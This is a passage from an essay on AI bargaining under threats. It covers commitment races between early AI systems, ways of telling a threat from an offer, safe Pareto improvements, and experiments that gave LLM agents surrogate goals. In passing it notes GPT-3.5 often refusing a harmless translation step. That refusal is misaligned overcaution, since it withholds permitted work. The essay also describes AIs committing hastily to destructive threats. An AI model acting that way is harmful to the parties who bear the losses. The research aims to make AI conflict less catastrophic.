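The agent simulates her and finds that she writes 9. It then looks for a proof that one of its options leads to $10, then $9, and so on down the list. It finds no proof for any amount above $1, because writing a number above 1 would take the total past 10. It does find a proof that writing 1 leads to $1, so it writes 1 and gets $1, while she gets $9.

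Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable, and suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent gives her a kind of "epistemic high ground". But she hasn't outwitted the agent, since a rock with 9 carved on it would have done just as well. The agent loses because it is the only one that adapts to the other's number.

In ordinary blackmail by a predictor, the threatener adapts to the target, and a target that refuses benefits from her skill at forecasting. When the threatener has committed herself, the target adapts instead. If it can verify her commitment, it knows exactly what it will lose by refusing and, like the agent in the game, accepts the smaller loss.

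Whether the agent should settle depends again on how many opponents it can't influence. Compared with an even split of $5 each, giving in to a claim of $9 costs the agent $4, and holding out for $5 against someone who won't move costs it $5. If a share r of players write 9 whatever they expect, and the rest write 9 only if they expect the agent to give in and otherwise write 5, then holding out yields $5(1 − r) on average and giving in yields $1. Holding out is therefore better if r is below 4/5. This threshold is D/L again, with a demand of 4 and a loss of 5. The proof-searching agent never makes this calculation, because it considers only its current opponent, a human it can prove will write 9.

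### Commitment races

If the one who adapts loses, everyone has a reason to stop adapting as early as possible. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applies this to what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice. Such agents give in to any commitment already in place, so each wants to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo says that committing too soon can be disastrous, and suggests that people who build advanced AI and let it modify itself may be creating this kind of situation.

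The disaster can happen in the number-picking game if two AIs each reason, in their first moments, that the other is a good predictor and will adapt. Both commit to 9, the total is 18, and neither gets anything. With a little more thought, each would have noticed that the other was in the same position and that 5 was available. But a player that stops to think may find that its opponent has already committed to 9, and then its best reply is 1. Agents in this race therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought about what to commit to.

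An early commitment to refuse blackmail has the same weakness. Suppose the new trading system commits to refusing everybody as soon as it starts running, because it guesses that 10% of threateners are committed. If the true figure is 90%, refusing costs $135 million on average, compared with $100 million for paying. A few seconds of research before committing might have corrected the guess.

One proposed remedy is for an agent to settle on its own commitment before simulating its opponent, so that the opponent's stubbornness can't influence the choice. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this idea. Its author then added that both parties would have to think clearly about which commitment to make and complete it. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on a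 weaker claim, that if the two sides' commitments overlap a little, the proposal keeps the overlap from escalating into disaster. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop the two sides from racing to commit first.

An early AI's starting beliefs may leave things out, so UDT may not remove the need for haste. *Open-minded updatelessness* is about agents that haven't conceived of some relevant possibility, and about races that push early AI systems into adopting an updateless policy in that condition. The trading system might commit to refusing without having thought of a threatener who ignores forecasts. The proposed solution is that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its starting beliefs to include it and then re-evaluates its plan using the revised beliefs.

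In the blackmail case, the system would estimate how common it would have thought committed threateners were if it had considered them at the start, and refuse to pay if that estimate was below D/L. As before, it must not count the letter as evidence. It is less clear how to apply the remedy to things an agent has worked out by reasoning. An agent can set aside a letter, but to set aside its own deduction that the Baron's program never backs down, it would have to pretend not to have done some of its thinking.

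Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable AI to avoid these traps. Others doubt it, because an AI can be good at single-agent problems without being good at this one, and because people may build bad commitments into early systems before they can think the matter through. The doubters are more convincing about a system in its first second of operation, when it has had the least time to think and has the most reason to hurry.

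### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent could try to avoid all this by never giving in to threats, but it would have to know which proposals are threats. Yudkowsky himself says that an agent benefits from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers, so it shouldn't simply reject every proposal.

The usual answer appeals to a baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* describes a blackmailer as someone who leaves her target with two options, both worse for him than if she had done nothing. A trader also offers a choice, but her customer would be worse off if she did nothing. Once a threat has arrived, however, the outcome in which the blackmailer did nothing is no longer possible. The recipient of a blackmail letter and the owner of a leaking factory who gets a plumber's quote can both face a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. An agent that looks only at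 these amounts can't tell the letter from the quote, and it would treat a promise not to blow up someone's car as a gift.

Doing nothing is not always the right baseline either. One commenter imagines a man who offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. If he does nothing, the child drowns, yet his demand feels like blackmail because he ought to help for free. In a firefighters' strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public because they disagree about what each side owes.

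Another commenter proposes distinguishing threats from offers, without relying on morality, by what the other party would do if she thought the agent couldn't respond to incentives. A blackmailer's demand is a threat because she would leave such an agent alone, whereas a shopkeeper's price is an offer because he would keep his goods. A decent man would save the child anyway, so his demand is a threat, but the same demand from someone who truly didn't care about the child would be an offer.

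By this test, a committed threatener is making an offer. She would plant the virus even if her target were a rock, so she is selling the virus's removal for $100 million. That agrees with the finding that an agent should pay when r is high enough. But the test also gives threateners an incentive to become people who would do the harm anyway, as the commenter who proposed it recognized. To close this loophole, the agent has to ask why the threatener became committed, and whether she would have done so if she had expected agents like it to refuse.

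Another suggestion is to distinguish threats from trades by what the agent's policy encourages. Paying blackmailers will lead more people to look for the agent's secrets, which it doesn't want, while buying from traders will lead more people to stock what it does want. This is the most useful of the proposals because it gives the distinction a purpose, but it makes the rule against threats redundant. An agent that can work out what each policy encourages can compare the policies directly, as the r < D/L rule does, without first deciding whether the letter is a threat or an offer to trade.

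### Safe Pareto improvements

If the target has committed to refusing and the threatener has committed to punishing refusal, the threatener carries out her threat and both sides lose. Even if nobody can say who should have given way, they might agree beforehand to make this outcome less destructive. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as before, and someone better off, however they would have played the original game.

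Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player has an extra option, Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose it, because swerving is always better.

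Before playing, the two agree to settle the matter with a "token game". Each writes down Dare or Swerve, and they have bound themselves to take certain actions and make certain payments depending on what they wrote. If the first wrote Dare and the second Swerve, the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both wrote Dare, they choose at random between really daring and really swerving, with odds that give each −2 on average. Every payoff v in the original has become 0.5v + 2.5:

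| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Because each player's payoffs have only been rescaled, the players have the same strategic reasons to dare or swerve as before. They can therefore accept the token game even if each is convinced that the other would have swerved. The Baron and the Countess can't agree on who was going to win, and the token game doesn't require them to.

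The argument assumes that players never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Players must also be able to make binding joint commitments before the game starts, and this version needs a way to transfer utility. The earlier *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studied promises that others can check by watching the game, including promises not to use certain actions.

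The 2026 paper tested how often such agreements exist in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments in token games made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players must choose one. Payments tended to make that choice harder because they let the players fight over how to divide the gain. Some of the original conflict therefore returns, although with less at stake if every improvement they are considering beats playing the original game.

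The best-known proposal for threats is a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

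In the virus case, a surrogate goal would protect the company from the $150 million loss but not from the $100 million demand. The system would still pay as often as before, so the threatener would have no reason to object, whereas a policy of never giving in would take away her income. The company also wouldn't need to estimate r or decide who ought to win.

The arrangement works only if Alice believes the agent really cares equally about both harms. An agent that knows the surrogate harm is fake might refuse more often, and she would go back to the real threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could avoid refusing surrogate threats more often. Each of their 101 scenarios paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a three-step method in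 which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5, an older model, often refused to do the translation and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in to a threat or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, which real threats may not have. The experiments measured how targets respond, not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

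A surrogate goal also works only if it is in place, and the threatener knows about it, before she chooses what to threaten. The company could have written one into the trading system's code for the researcher to find. That wouldn't have helped against someone who had committed a year earlier to planting that particular virus, and the system gains nothing by adopting one after the virus is in place.
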